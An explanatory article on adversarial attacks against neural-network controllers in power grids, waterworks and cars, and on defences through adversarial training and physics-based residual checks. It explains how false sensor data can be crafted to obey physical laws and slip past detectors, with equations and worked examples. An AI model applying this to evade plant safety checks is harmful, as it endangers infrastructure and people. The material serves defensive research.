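# Adversarial training and physics-aware defences for AI controllers in cyber-physical systems

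## How a controller can be misled and what physics can reveal

A cyber-physical system is a physical process that networked computers measure and control. Power grids, waterworks, chemical plants and cars with automatic cruise control are examples. According to *Cyber-Physical Systems Security* (Cardenas, 2021), Helen Gill of the US National Science Foundation coined the term in 2006 so that researchers could study the problems these industries share.

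A controller turns measurements into actions. Engineers have traditionally derived controllers from equations that describe the process, whereas a learned controller is a trained model, usually a neural network. A well-known weakness of neural networks is that small, carefully chosen errors in the input can produce large errors in the output. Such an error might give a photo the wrong caption, but in a car it can make the brakes come on too late.

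Two kinds of defence address this weakness. Adversarial training exposes a model during training to inputs or disturbances chosen to make it fail. Physical-consistency constraints use known laws of motion, flow or balance to limit, detect or repair false data. Much recent research is about how the two can work together.

Attacks on infrastructure are also getting easier to plan. The security company Frenos tested ten AI models on planning attacks against industrial systems, and three produced attack plans in roughly 90% of attempts (Sabin, *AI is getting better at hacking power, water systems*, 2026). The plans were not carried out on running plants.

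### Once round the control loop

Sensors measure the process. A network carries the readings to the controller, which computes a command, and actuators such as valves, motors and brakes execute it. The process changes and the sensors measure it again. Operators usually have a supervisory computer above this loop, which they use to watch the process and change the controller's settings.

Adaptive cruise control, which keeps a car at a safe distance from the one in front, is a small but complete example of a control loop. A radar measures the gap between the cars. *Extending Adaptive Cruise Control with Machine Learning Intrusion Detection Systems* (Ben Othmane, Konapalli and Mareedu, 2026) describes a conventional controller that computes an acceleration from a target speed and a spacing error, the difference between the measured gap and the desired one. The engine and brakes produce that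 acceleration, and the radar then measures a slightly different gap.

Cardenas marks eight places where an attacker can enter, covering every part of the control system. The attacker can take over a sensor and send false readings, or delay or block true readings on the sensor's link to the controller, so that the controller works from stale data. The attacker can also block the controller's commands or make an actuator do something other than what was commanded. Other targets are the controller itself, the supervisory computer and the supervisory computer's links. Finally, an attacker can disrupt the physical process directly by damaging the equipment.

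Real attacks have used several of these methods. In 2000 a contractor in Queensland, Australia, used a laptop and radio to pose as a pumping station, and over three months released more than 750,000 gallons of raw sewage. The Stuxnet worm, discovered in 2010, sent wrong speeds to the motors of uranium centrifuges in Iran while the compromised controller reported normal operation to the control room. Cardenas recounts that in one variant the attackers recorded 21 seconds of valid sensor values and replayed them throughout the attack.

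An attacker who gets into a plant's network may face few further barriers, because two protocols that many plants still use, Modbus (1979) and DNP3 (1993), have no way in their original form to verify who sent a command. *Autonomous Cyber Resilience via a Co-Evolutionary Arms Race* (Malikussaid and Sutiyo, 2025) points out that any device on the network can tell a cooling pump's controller to stop the pump, and the controller will do it. Some attacks don't require breaking into the network. For example, a loudspeaker can disturb a drone's gyroscope and make it give a false reading, even though no one has tampered with the sensor or the network.

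Most research concentrates on measurements. A mapping study that shares Cardenas's title, *Cyber-Physical Systems Security* (2016), found that about 85% of the studies it covered dealt with sensors, and more than half dealt only with sensors. It also quotes the remark that an attack on a sensor can equally be read as an attack on the link between sensor and receiver. The controller gets the same wrong number either way. Attacks that replace or shift the measurements or messages a controller receives are commonly called false data injection.

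### Controllers, forecasters and attack detectors

"AI in the loop" can refer to three different kinds of model, and a result about one may not apply to the others. The consequences in the table follow *Technical Report on Resilient and Secure Large-Scale Energy Internet Systems* (Zografopoulos, Largman and colleagues, 2026), which lists them for the power grid.

| Trained model | What it puts out | What happens when an attack succeeds |
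|---|---|---|
| Controller | An action, such as an acceleration or a valve position | Unsafe or destabilising control actions |
| Forecaster | A prediction, such as tomorrow's load or price | Wrong schedules for generators and reserves |
| Attack detector | A verdict, normal or attack | Another attack goes unnoticed |

Only the controller moves the plant directly. A bad forecast does its damage later, through a schedule, so there may be time to notice. A fooled detector causes no physical harm itself, but it fails to flag whatever is causing the harm. The three should therefore be evaluated differently. Even if a detector catches 95% of attacks in a test, an engineer cannot tell from that figure how far the plant would drift during the other 5%.

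The distinction is easy to miss because the literature focuses so heavily on detectors. In Malikussaid and Sutiyo's system, which is typical, a "red" agent learns to find stealthy, physically plausible attacks on a simulated plant, and a "blue" agent learns to detect them. No controller in the system is trained to withstand attacks. *A Minimally Informed Black-Box Fake-Report Attack on DRL Traffic-Signal Control* (2026) describes an attack on the controller itself, a model that runs traffic lights and was trained by reinforcement learning, which uses trial and reward. False reports cause the model to change the lights at the wrong time.

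Government guidance treats AI in industrial control as a source of risk even without an attack. *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), by the US and Australian cybersecurity agencies CISA and ASD's ACSC, lists process models that drift over time and bypasses of safety processes among the risks operators must manage.

### The vocabulary of attacks

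The US standards institute NIST (2025) defines an adversarial example as an input that closely resembles an original one but changes the model's output to what the attacker wants. The attacker makes it while the finished model is running. Tampering with the training data is a different attack, called poisoning.

Saying that false readings closely resemble the true ones requires a measure of the difference. A norm-bounded attack may add any change δ to the list of true readings x, provided the size of δ is at most ε, written ‖δ‖ ≤ ε. Under the most common measure of size, the maximum norm, no single reading may change by more than ε. The attacker faces no other restriction. This rule makes sense for a photograph, where every entry is the brightness of a pixel. It seems odd for a car, where one entry is in metres and the next in metres per second, so ε has no meaning until the readings are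 rescaled.

The stricter alternative is a physically feasible attack, in which the falsified data still obey the physical equations and device limits. In the power-grid example in *Learning Without Adversarial Training* (2026), the false readings must satisfy the grid's power-flow equations, stay within operating limits and not exceed a set error at any measuring point.

Attackers also differ in what they know. NIST calls an attack white-box when the attacker has full knowledge of the model, including its training data and architecture, black-box when the attacker has little or no knowledge and can at most query the model and see its outputs, and grey-box when the attacker's knowledge is somewhere in between. Wang, Ko and colleagues (2023) found no agreed definitions of these terms in the papers they surveyed for *Evasion Attack and Defense on Machine Learning Models in Cyber-Physical Systems*.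 Their own "black-box" attacker may hold part or even all of the training data, which would usually be grey-box by NIST's definitions. It is therefore safer to check what the attacker in a given experiment knew and could access than to rely on the label.

Researchers disagree about which attacker matters. Wang and colleagues leave white-box attacks out of their survey because an outsider will very rarely have complete knowledge of a plant's model. NIST studies them because they test a system against the worst case. Both are right, but about different questions. An operator who wants to know how likely an incident is should look at weak attackers, such as the one in the traffic-light paper, who controls a single node, observes only its own approach to the junction and has a limited budget of false messages. Anyone testing whether a defence works should assume an adaptive attacker, who knows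 the defence and designs the attack around it.

Nominal performance is how well the system works when nobody attacks it, and attacked performance is how well it works under a stated attack with a stated limit. Neither figure is enough alone. A car that always stays 100 m behind the one in front will avoid a crash under almost any false gap reading, but keeping that distance is impractical in normal driving.

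### Why image-style attacks fit plants badly

Researchers first studied adversarial examples on images, and early work on power grids borrowed its attack methods from there. Image attacks usually assume that the attacker can see and change every pixel and need not worry about how pixels relate to one another. *ConAML* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2020) explains why none of the equivalent assumptions holds in a physical plant.

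Sensors in a grid or a waterworks are spread over a wide area, so an attacker will typically gain access to only some of them. Li and colleagues therefore allow changes only at the compromised sensors and assume that the attacker cannot even read the others. A norm-bounded attack instead changes every reading slightly. If a model has learned to tolerate a 1% error in each of fifty readings, there is no particular reason to expect it to tolerate a 40% error in one.

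Physical laws also tie readings together. Suppose a wire splits in two and three meters measure the current, 10 amperes before the split and 6 and 4 after it. By Kirchhoff's law, the first reading must equal the sum of the others. An attacker who raises the first reading to 11 must also raise one of the others, or a simple error check will flag the data. Similar rules apply to water pipes. Li and colleagues write these laws as a matrix equation, ΦM = c, which the false readings must satisfy just as the true ones do. M holds the readings from the compromised sensors, and each row of Φ represents one law.

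The attacker also has little time, because a false reading must be ready before the sensor's next sample is due. Wang and colleagues expect attackers to prepare offline, on a copy of the victim's model. The defender faces the same time limit. Hatami, Pham and colleagues (2026) note in *Securing AI Agents in Cyber-Physical Systems* that a protective relay in a power grid may run on a 4-millisecond cycle, so a check that needs 15 to 20 seconds of signal is too slow for its control loop.

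Zografopoulos and colleagues reproduce a comparison that shows the effect of the physical laws. The attack is the fast gradient sign method, which shifts every input by the same amount in whichever direction increases the model's error. Against an image classifier, a larger shift quickly raises the attack's success rate while the picture hardly changes. Against a detector of false grid data, the success rate stays low, and the mismatch between the readings and the grid's equations grows steadily, crossing the alarm threshold before the attack works well.

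Attacks that obey physical laws can still threaten a plant. Li and colleagues built attacks that respect linear physical laws and got past trained detectors in simulations of a power grid and a water treatment system. *Constrained Adversarial Perturbation* (Nishad, Mukhoty and colleagues, 2025) extended the idea to nonlinear rules and counted an attack as successful only if it fooled the model and kept every rule. Across several fields, from lending to cyber-physical systems, its method had a success rate 2.9 to 47.9 percentage points higher than the strongest earlier method. An image-style test can therefore overstate the threat by including changes that a basic check would catch, or understate it by leaving out the large, coordinated changes to a few sensors that a competent attacker would prefer. All of this evidence comes from detectors and other classifiers. The reasoning should also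 apply to controllers, but fewer measurements are available for them.

Controllers add a difficulty that classifiers do not have, which is feedback. When a classifier mislabels one photograph, the next one arrives unharmed. When a controller acts on a false reading, it changes the process, and the next decision starts from the changed state. Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *TRACER*, write this out for a car that follows another. Let F be the rule that gives the follower's acceleration from the gap s, its own speed v and the relative speed Δv, and let the attacker add errors α to each reading. To a first approximation the acceleration is then wrong by

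d = (∂F/∂s)·α_s + (∂F/∂v)·α_v + (∂F/∂Δv)·α_Δv

Each term is the error in a reading times the controller's sensitivity to that reading. The first sensitivity, to the gap, is positive because any sensible driver accelerates more when there is more room ahead, so an overstated gap makes the car go faster than it should. If d is 0.5 m/s² for four seconds, the car ends up 2 m/s too fast and 4 m too close.

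Feedback also helps the defender. In this example, a single false reading that lasts a tenth of a second changes the speed by only 0.05 m/s. The controller can correct that error at the next accurate reading, so the attacks to worry about are mostly those that persist.

### The physical residual

The physical laws that restrict an attacker also let the defender check sensor readings. A physical model predicts what a sensor should read next, and the difference between the reading and the prediction is the physical residual. If the residual exceeds a threshold, a physical consistency check raises an alarm.

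Suppose a car is following another at a gap of 20.0 m and closing at 1 m/s, with new readings every 0.1 s. The gap should shrink by 0.1 m between readings, so the predicted next reading is 19.9 m. If the radar reports 21.9 m, the residual is 2.0 m, which exceeds the alarm threshold of 0.3 m and triggers the alarm.

The threshold must be above zero because sensors are noisy and the prediction ignores acceleration. Ignoring acceleration adds little error, since even a relative acceleration of 8 m/s² between the cars, about what full braking produces, would change the gap by just 0.04 m in a tenth of a second. For the reading of 21.9 m to be true, the gap would have to open at an average of 19 m/s right after it had been closing.

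Note that 21.9 m is a perfectly ordinary distance between two cars. A check that compares each reading with the range of past values would let it through. Cardenas separates these two approaches, and expects checks based on physical laws to raise fewer false alarms than checks based on history. Three laws do most of the work in this field:

- Kinematics: the next gap equals the present gap plus the relative speed times the time step, where relative speed is the leader's speed minus the follower's.
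- Power-flow balance: at every junction of a grid, the power that comes in equals the power that goes out.
- Conservation of mass: the water in a tank changes by what flows in minus what flows out.

Power grids have long used a check of this kind. Operators cannot measure everything, so a program called a state estimator finds the voltages that best fit the available readings, and bad-data detection raises an alarm when some readings fit poorly. *Exposing Noise-Deficiency Signatures of Deep Learning-Based False Data Injection Attacks* (2026) describes this as the standard defence at the estimator. It was originally designed to find broken equipment, and a residual does not show whether a sensor is broken or under attack. The difference matters because faults happen by chance, while *Analysis, detection and control of secure and safe cyber-physical control systems* (2026) stresses that attacks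 are deliberate. An attacker who knows the equations can sometimes choose false data that leave no residual.

The prediction can also come from a trained model, in which case the residual is only as reliable as that model. Wang and colleagues give the example of a tank of sulphuric acid. The level was 58 cm, the model predicts 60 cm next, and the attacker's reading is 70 cm. The residual of 10 cm exceeds the 5 cm threshold, so the alarm sounds. The attacker then alters a second sensor, which brings the residual down to 3 cm. A fixed conservation law is harder to manipulate this way, but it also depends on accurate inputs. In the car example, the prediction of 19.9 m is only as accurate as the reading of the closing speed.

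### Where the defences join the loop

Adversarial training happens before the controller goes into service and adds no parts to the running control loop. The trainer finds the change, within a set limit, that hurts the current model most, then adjusts the model to cope with it. Mathematically, this is minimising a maximum.

Physical knowledge can also be used at other points. During training, it can limit the simulated attacker to physically possible data, or shape the model itself so that its outputs are consistent with physical laws. In the running system, a consistency check can be placed between the network and the controller, and a safety filter can replace any of the controller's commands that a model predicts would be unsafe.

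An alarm is of little use unless the system responds to it. Ben Othmane and colleagues switch the car to emergency braking because the usual safeguard, a Kalman filter that blends noisy speed readings with a prediction, tolerates injected speeds only up to a certain size. Yang and colleagues hand control to a learned recovery policy that brings the car back towards normal following. Cardenas describes a simpler remedy, which is to feed the controller the predicted value in place of the suspect one. This works for a short while, but the prediction drifts away from reality because no physical model is perfect. Any response will sometimes follow a false alarm, and a car that brakes hard on an open road for no reason endangers the driver behind.

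A hybrid physics-aware defence combines the two families to divide the work between them. In the car, the check removes the 2.0 m error and any other error above 0.3 m. The learned controller then only has to handle errors of up to 0.3 m, which is far easier to train for than larger errors. These small errors can still add up from one reading to the next.

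## Training a controller against an adversary

A consistency check misses errors too small to raise an alarm, so the controller has to tolerate them. Random errors of that size tend to cancel out, but an attacker can search for the combination that does the most damage. Adversarial training exposes the controller to that combination beforehand.

### Minimising a maximum

Aleksander Madry and colleagues gave adversarial training its standard form in 2018, for image classifiers. Abdollahpoorrostam, Cuturi and colleagues (2026), in *Brenier Meets Adversarial Training*, write the objective as

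min over θ of E[ max { f(θ, z) : ‖z − ẑ‖ ≤ ε } ]

Here θ is the model's adjustable weights, ẑ is a true training example, z is an altered version of it, and f is the loss, which is high when the model does badly. In the inner maximum, the attacker searches for the worst altered example within the limit ε. In the outer minimum, the trainer adjusts the weights to lower the average (E) of these worst-case losses over the training data.

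Let g₁, g₂ and so on be the sensitivity of the loss to each reading. If the attacker can change each reading by at most ε, and ε is very small, the best attack shifts every reading by the full ε, up or down according to the sign of its sensitivity. This adds about ε·(|g₁| + |g₂| + …) to the loss, so adversarial training is, to a first approximation, ordinary training plus a penalty on sensitivity. In the car from the previous section, the penalty would favour a controller that reacts less strongly to its gap reading, which also makes it slower to react when the gap really does shrink.

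For larger changes, the loss is no longer linear, so the formula does not hold. The trainer then has to search for a damaging input, and the model learns to resist only the attacks that the search can find.

### Many decisions in a row

A Markov decision process is the usual model for a series of decisions linked by feedback. At time t the plant is in state s_t, the controller takes action a_t and receives a reward r, and the plant moves to a new state that depends only on the present state and the action. The return is the sum of all rewards, with later ones discounted by a factor γ slightly below 1.

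Huan Zhang and colleagues added an attacker to this model in 2020 and called the result a state-adversarial Markov decision process. The attacker, ν, replaces the true state with a false one from an allowed set B(s_t), and the controller, π, acts on what it sees:

max over π, min over ν, of E[ Σ γᵗ · r(s_t, a_t) ], where a_t = π(ν(s_t)) and ν(s_t) is in B(s_t)

A false reading does harm only through the action it leads the controller to take. The plant's next state still depends on its true state and that action, and the reward depends on what really happened.

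Because small errors can add up, choosing the most damaging false reading at each step may not do the most damage over a series of decisions. If the controller is held fixed, the attacker's problem is a Markov decision process, so a trainer can train a second agent to solve it. This takes a lot of computation, so many trainers instead attack one decision at a time, using the controller's own estimate of future reward to judge the damage.

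### Projected gradient descent, step by step

The standard search method is projected gradient descent (PGD). Chung and Zhang (2026), in *Utilizing Adversarial Training for Robust Voltage Control*, use it against a controller that scores every available action by the future reward it expects. Their attack tries to push the controller towards the action with the lowest score:

1. Start from a random point within the allowed distance δ of the true readings.
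2. Work out, for each reading, whether raising or lowering it would bring the controller closer to its worst action. This is the gradient.
3. Move every reading by a small fixed step α in the harmful direction.
4. Pull any reading that is now more than δ from its true value back to the limit. This is the projection.
5. Repeat from step 2, K times in all.

Each step is s⁽ᵏ⁺¹⁾ = Π[ s⁽ᵏ⁾ + α·sign(∇J(s⁽ᵏ⁾)) ], where J measures the damage and Π is the projection. The attack increases J, but the method is called "descent" because it is more often used to minimise something. Chung and Zhang set δ to 0.1, α to 0.0125 and K to 20. A reading can move 0.25 in 20 steps, and the allowed range is 0.2 wide, so the search can reach either end from any starting point.

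The fast gradient sign method takes a single step of the full size δ. If damage rises steadily with the error, both methods produce the same error. But if the damage peaks when a reading is 0.04 too high and then falls, the single step goes to 0.1, well past the peak, whereas PGD climbs to about 0.04 and stays near it. Chung and Zhang follow Madry and colleagues in treating PGD as the strongest attack that uses only gradients, and expect a controller that withstands it to withstand weaker gradient attacks too. This is a rule of thumb, and it does not cover an attacker who plans several decisions ahead.

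### Three things an adversary can change

Besides giving controllers false readings, researchers have made training harder by using adversaries that push the machine or alter its physical properties.

| The adversary changes | What this stands for | What usually limits it |
|---|---|---|
| Observations | False sensor data | Largest error in any reading |
| Forces on the body | Wind, collisions, a hijacked actuator | Largest force |
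| Physical parameters | A plant that differs from its model | A price on every change, within fixed bounds |

False data injection corrupts a controller's readings, so the controller acts on an incorrect estimate of the plant's state. An unexpected force makes the plant harder to control but leaves the readings accurate. A controller's success against such forces is therefore weak evidence that it is safe against false data.

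Pinto and colleagues introduced robust adversarial reinforcement learning (RARL) in 2017. In RARL, a second agent, the force adversary, learns to apply forces to the simulated body and gains whatever reward the controller loses. The two agents train in turns. Lee and Lee (2026) rebuilt the method for comparison in *Taming the Adversary*, training each agent for ten episodes while the other stayed fixed.

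The work on physical parameters by Abdollahpoorrostam and colleagues uses the cart-pole, a textbook task in which a cart moves left or right to keep a pole upright. The adversary chooses the pole's mass, between 0.05 and 0.2 kg, and its half-length, between 0.25 and 0.75 m. It maximises f(θ, z) − λ‖z − ẑ‖², where the second term is a penalty that grows with the square of the change and replaces a hard limit. A smaller λ reduces the penalty and makes the adversary stronger.

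A gradient-based adversary needs an estimate of how a slightly longer pole would affect the length of an episode. The raw score does not provide this, because it is 1 for every step until the pole falls and 0 afterwards. The researchers therefore replaced it with a smooth estimate of the chance of staying upright and calculated derivatives through the whole simulated run.

They also found a flaw in the usual procedure, which searches for a worst case separately for each training example. Suppose the search turns the lighter of two poles into a very heavy one and the heavier into a very light one. Swapping the results would produce the same two hard cases with less total change, leaving the adversary room to create harder ones. One remedy pools the results of all the searches, gives each example the result that suits it best and then searches again. The other trains a neural network to turn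 ordinary poles into hard ones, with a design that prevents such wasteful crossings.

The table gives the average number of steps before the pole fell or the cart left its track, out of a possible 1,000, with λ = 1. The heavier and shorter poles and the stronger gravity were outside the range used in training.

| Training | Original | Heavier pole | Shorter pole | Stronger gravity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
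| No adversary | 186 | 179 | 156 | 158 |
| Separate searches | 342 | 279 | 236 | 238 |
| Pooled searches | 570 | 426 | 342 | 340 |
| Network without crossings | 829 | 725 | 562 | 473 |

Adversaries with better search produced better controllers, even on the original pole. Part of the gain on the original pole may come from better training in general, because cart-pole is an easy task and a controller that fails after 186 steps under normal conditions has not learned it well. The best controller came from the most restrained adversary tested. With the network method, the score on the original pole was 771 with λ = 0.1, 774 with λ = 0.5 and 829 with λ = 1.

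### Hardening a voltage controller

The study by Chung and Zhang deals with false data directly. Their controller keeps voltages steady on a simulated distribution network with 123 buses, the junctions where lines, loads and generators meet. Twenty of the buses have solar panels, whose output is hard to predict. Once an hour, for 24 hours, the controller sets four kinds of device:

- Smart inverters on the solar panels, which supply or absorb reactive power, the part of the flow that supports voltage without doing useful work.
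- Capacitor banks, which are either on or off.
- Tap changers on transformers, which raise or lower the voltage by up to 10% in 32 small steps.
- Batteries, which charge or discharge.

The controller receives the voltage at every bus, the batteries' charge and the previous settings of the other devices. Its reward is the negative sum of penalties for voltage deviations, operating the devices and power lost in the lines, so a reward closer to zero is better.

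The controller is a double deep Q-network. A Q-network estimates the future reward of each possible action, and the controller takes the action with the highest estimate. The highest of many noisy estimates is usually too high, so the double version uses one copy of the network to choose the action and another to score it.

Training ran for 9,000 episodes, each one simulated day. The first 1,000 were free of attacks, so that the controller could learn the ordinary task. After that, with probability 0.5, the trainer replaced the voltage readings of the next state with a version falsified by 20 steps of PGD. The learning target for an action became

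r + γ·Q(s′_adv, a*)

where s′_adv is the falsified next state and a* the action the controller would choose on seeing it. An action now earns a high score only if it leads to a situation that the controller can still manage when the next readings are false.

The attack was severe. Grid engineers express voltages as a fraction of their nominal value, and the permitted band here was 0.95 to 1.05. If the limit of 0.1 is in the same units, a bus at its nominal voltage could appear to be anywhere from 0.90 to 1.10.

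Chung and Zhang trained one controller without attacks, one against the single-step attack and one against PGD. They then tested each for 50 simulated days on load patterns held back from training.

| Trained against | Reward, no attack | Reward, single-step attack | Reward, PGD attack | Violations, single-step attack | Violations, PGD attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | −7.11 | −23.34 | −19.96 | 3,000 | 5,437 |
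| Single-step attack | −6.88 | −9.43 | −10.35 | 0 | 257 |
| PGD | −6.73 | −9.16 | −8.49 | 0 | 0 |

Without an attack, voltages under the unhardened controller left the permitted band 650 times, or about 0.5 times an hour. PGD raised the rate to 4.5 times an hour. The single-step attack caused far fewer violations than PGD but reduced the controller's reward more.

Chung and Zhang explain that PGD caused more violations because it adjusted the falsified readings more precisely. It pushed only 44% of them to the limit, whereas the single-step attack pushed 92% there. PGD lowered the controller's estimate of future reward by 1.88, about twice as much as the single-step attack did, and so steered the controller towards worse actions.

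This does not explain why the reward fell less. Part of the reason is that a violation counts once, however far the voltage strays, while the reward also reflects the size of the deviation, the wear on devices and the power lost. Large errors in almost every reading may have led the controller to switch devices needlessly or push a few voltages very far outside the band. Chung and Zhang do not report the three penalties separately, so this is a guess. Both attacks also target the controller's estimate of the reward rather than the reward itself, and that estimate may be poor for readings unlike those in its training. For an operator who must keep voltages within the band, PGD was clearly the more damaging attack.

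After training against PGD, the controller had no violations under either attack. PGD reduced its reward by 26%, compared with 181% for the unhardened controller. The controller trained on single-step attacks withstood them but still had 257 violations under PGD, which supports the advice to train against the stronger attack. Hardening did add work for the equipment in one case, as the PGD-trained controller made 8.7 switches per hour under the single-step attack, compared with 6.2 under PGD.

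Nominal performance improved slightly, from −7.11 to −6.73. Chung and Zhang suggest that attacks made the controller explore more situations during training. As with the cart-pole, the comparison may overstate the benefit of adversarial training, because a controller with 650 violations on ordinary days is a weak baseline. The paper also reports no spread across repeated training runs, so a 5% difference could be chance. The much larger gain under attack is harder to dismiss, but the test attacks had the same limit and number of steps as those in training. They were also norm-bounded and did not have to be physically feasible.

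### Why a strong adversary can ruin the lesson

Chung and Zhang delayed their attacks because introducing strong ones too early made learning unstable. This problem is common and has several causes.

The simplest problem is that the adversary can overpower the controller. Lee and Lee point out that an adversary rewarded only for the controller's losses can always gain by applying stronger disturbances. The controller then faces disturbances that no action could overcome, and learns nothing about which actions are better. The same mismatch can arise if the adversary learns faster than the controller.

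A robot that has fallen also learns poorly, for a related reason. *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning with Risk Sensitivity and Critic Consistency Regularization* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) examined 50,000 training steps of a simulated walking robot under an unregulated force adversary. The robot spent much of its time low, tilted and barely moving, so it had little experience of the good walking it was supposed to learn to maintain under attack.

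Attacks also make estimates of future reward less accurate. Many learning methods train two estimators, called critics, and use the lower estimate to avoid overestimating the reward. Wu and colleagues note that the critics disagree more under attack, so the lower estimate is more often far too low. They also cite a finding by Kaiqing Zhang, Hu and Başar (2020) that RARL can be unstable even for linear systems with quadratic costs, which are among the easiest control problems.

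#### CoDRA: making force expensive

Lee and Lee's remedy is called cost-to-disturbance ratio adversarial training, or CoDRA. The adversary no longer maximises the controller's total cost, J₁. It maximises the ratio J₁/J₂, where J₂ is the total of the squared forces it has used. Taking the logarithm turns the ratio into a difference, and the adversary's learning step becomes

∇J₁/J₁ − ∇J₂/J₂

The adversary gains from a change only if it raises the cost by a larger percentage than it raises the squared force. For example, pushing 10% harder throughout raises the squared force by 21%, so it helps only if the cost rises by more than 21%. In a linear system that starts at rest and has a quadratic cost, both would rise by exactly 21%, so the adversary could gain only by choosing better moments to push. The controller is still trained to reduce the same cost, and there is no extra setting to tune.

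Lee and Lee tested CoDRA on two simulated carts, one balancing a single pendulum and the other a double pendulum, with 20 training runs per method. For the tests, they replaced the adversary with a constant sideways force. On the double pendulum, CoDRA had the lowest cost at every force. At force 4, its cost was 2.63, compared with 5.13 for RARL. Its pendulum fell in 8% of episodes, compared with at least 54% for each of the five main alternatives. At force 6, above the training limit of 5, the costs were closer, at 7.29 for CoDRA and 8.01 for RARL, and CoDRA's pendulum fell in 78% of episodes.

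CoDRA also had a far lower nominal cost on this task, at 0.08 against about 1 for the best of those alternatives. To test whether the adversary was needed, Lee and Lee trained another controller under random forces. It did surprisingly well, beating the other alternatives at forces up to 2, but at force 2 its cost was still about four times CoDRA's.

CoDRA lost this advantage on the single pendulum. Its nominal cost was 1.91, against 0.59 for RARL, and it also did worse than RARL under the largest force, but results varied so much between runs that neither difference was statistically significant. Lee and Lee suggest that CoDRA helps most where an unregulated adversary does most harm, though two tasks are too few to confirm this. A double pendulum is hard to stabilise once it starts to fall, and a fall ends the episode, whereas a single pendulum recovers more easily.

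#### RACER: sparing a controller in trouble

Wu and colleagues' method, RACER, changes the adversary's reward to −(r + R(s)), where r is the controller's reward and R(s) measures how close the robot is to failing. For the walking robot, R grows when the torso drops below a set height, tilts or moves too fast. The adversary loses reward when the robot is in danger, which encourages it to push less in those states and harder when the robot is stable. In a separate comparison, an adversary that pushed harder in dangerous states made training markedly worse.

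RACER also adds a penalty when the two critics disagree. The penalty is proportional to the squared difference between their estimates, divided by the typical size of the estimates so that it works similarly across tasks.

Wu and colleagues used a tougher final test than Lee and Lee. They froze each trained controller and trained a new adversary specifically to defeat it. RACER had the highest average score on all four simulated tasks, but its lead was small compared with the variation between the five training runs. It scored 300 ± 47 on the running walker, against 258 ± 50 for RARL, and 310 ± 27 on the running cheetah, against 293 ± 42 for the best alternative. The standing hopper scores, 190 ± 191 against 153 ± 112, were too variable to show much. On the cart-pole, all the leading methods scored close to the maximum of 500.

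The results also seem sensitive to the weight of the critic penalty. A weight of 0.0001 improved average robustness on every task, but a weight of 0.001 made all four results worse than using no penalty. This difference may mean that the weight needs careful tuning, or only that five runs are too few to measure its effect reliably.

Both methods improve training by restraining the adversary, but a real attacker will not hold back when a plant is close to failure. Training against a restrained adversary can still produce a better controller, but the finished controller needs to be tested against unrestrained adversaries, like the newly trained ones in Wu and colleagues' final test.

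### Opponents that cut power lines

The transmission grid is a harder case because a failed line changes what the controller can achieve. Since 2019 the French grid operator RTE has run a competition called Learning to Run a Power Network, in which trained agents keep a simulated grid working. They do this mainly by changing how lines, generators and loads connect inside substations, which reroutes the power. If a line stays overloaded for too long, it disconnects, its power moves to other lines, and the failure can spread.

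The 2020 competition added an opponent that disconnects power lines. Omnes, Marot and Donnot described it that year in *Adversarial Training for a Continuous Robustness Control Problem in Power Systems*. The opponent follows a fixed policy and does not learn. It tests something close to the N−1 rule that real operators follow, which requires the grid to stay secure after the loss of any single component.

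van der Sar, Zocca and Bhulai (2025), in *Optimizing Power Grid Topologies with Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents with and without such an opponent on a small grid of 14 substations and tested each kind both ways. The results are averages over five training runs.

| Trained | Episodes completed, no opponent | Time survived, no opponent | Time survived, with opponent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without opponent | 78.6% | 87.3% | 4.7% |
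| With opponent | 35.4% | 57.9% | 5.7% |

No agent completed an episode against the opponent. Agents trained with it survived about one percentage point more of each episode, or roughly seven hours out of about four weeks, but completed fewer than half as many ordinary episodes. The two groups also had different training settings, so the opponent may not be responsible for the whole difference. The result is still very different from the voltage study, where hardening removed all violations without worsening normal operation.

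The most likely reason is that the opponent was too strong. More training cannot help a controller when no good action exists, and van der Sar and colleagues cite another group's finding that losing certain lines leaves the grid almost impossible to run. They recommend repeating the experiments with a more balanced opponent. The voltage controller's attacker could only falsify readings, so a good action was always available if the controller could find it.

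Making the task harder in stages cut training time with the opponent by about half, but survival against the opponent stayed at 5.7%, and the share of ordinary episodes completed fell to 20%.

Simple rules made more difference than training with the opponent. Agents trained with the opponent completed 35% of ordinary episodes when they acted once a line reached 95% of its capacity, and 68% when they waited until 99%. Another rule reconnects every lost line as soon as possible. When van der Sar and colleagues added this rule to agents trained without the opponent, survival against the opponent rose from 2.4% to 4.8%.

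Combining the best settings and training for five times as long raised survival to 8.6%. This still did not beat an untrained program that simulates each possible action on the grid and picks the one that minimises the load on the most heavily loaded line.

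## Limiting the training adversary to physically possible attacks

The voltage controller in the previous section learned to withstand false readings that violated the grid's physical laws. Ordinary bad-data detection might have rejected many of them. Training against impossible attacks wastes time, and a controller that tolerates them may be less responsive than it needs to be. The most direct remedy is to restrict the training adversary to false readings that obey those laws.

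### The worst case under physical laws

The trainer still adjusts the model to reduce its worst-case loss, but the search for the worst case is now

max over δ of f(θ, x + δ), subject to

- ‖δ‖ ≤ ε, the limit on size
- Φ(x + δ) = c, the balance equations
- g(x + δ) ≤ b, device limits such as the capacity of a pipe
- δᵢ = 0 at every sensor outside a set of at most k compromised ones

Here x is the list of true readings and δ is the falsification. The true readings satisfy the balance equations, so the falsified readings do too if Φδ = 0. Li and colleagues note that the sum of two falsifications that meet this condition also meets it, which lets a search build up an attack in small steps.

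The adversary can freely choose one more number for each sensor it compromises, and one fewer for each independent law the readings must satisfy. In the first section's example of three current meters, the first reading must equal the sum of the other two. An attacker who controls all three can choose two errors freely, and those determine the third. An attacker who controls two meters can choose one error freely, and an attacker who controls only one can't choose any, because changing a single reading would break Kirchhoff's law.

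Finding the worst set of sensors to compromise is a separate problem, since there are about 4 billion ways to choose ten sensors from 46. Li and colleagues fix the set in advance. Training this way may prepare the model only for attacks on that set.

### A false gap and a false speed

In the car-following example, false readings leave no residual in the kinematic check if

next gap error = gap error + speed error × 0.1 s

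where the speed error is the error in the relative speed. Suppose the present gap reading is accurate, and the adversary may change the relative speed by up to 0.5 m/s and the next gap by up to 0.5 m. Raising either reading makes the car accelerate more, so one unconstrained step raises both by the full amount. But a speed error of 0.5 m/s allows a gap error of only 0.05 m. The residual is 0.45 m, which exceeds the 0.3 m threshold and triggers the alarm.

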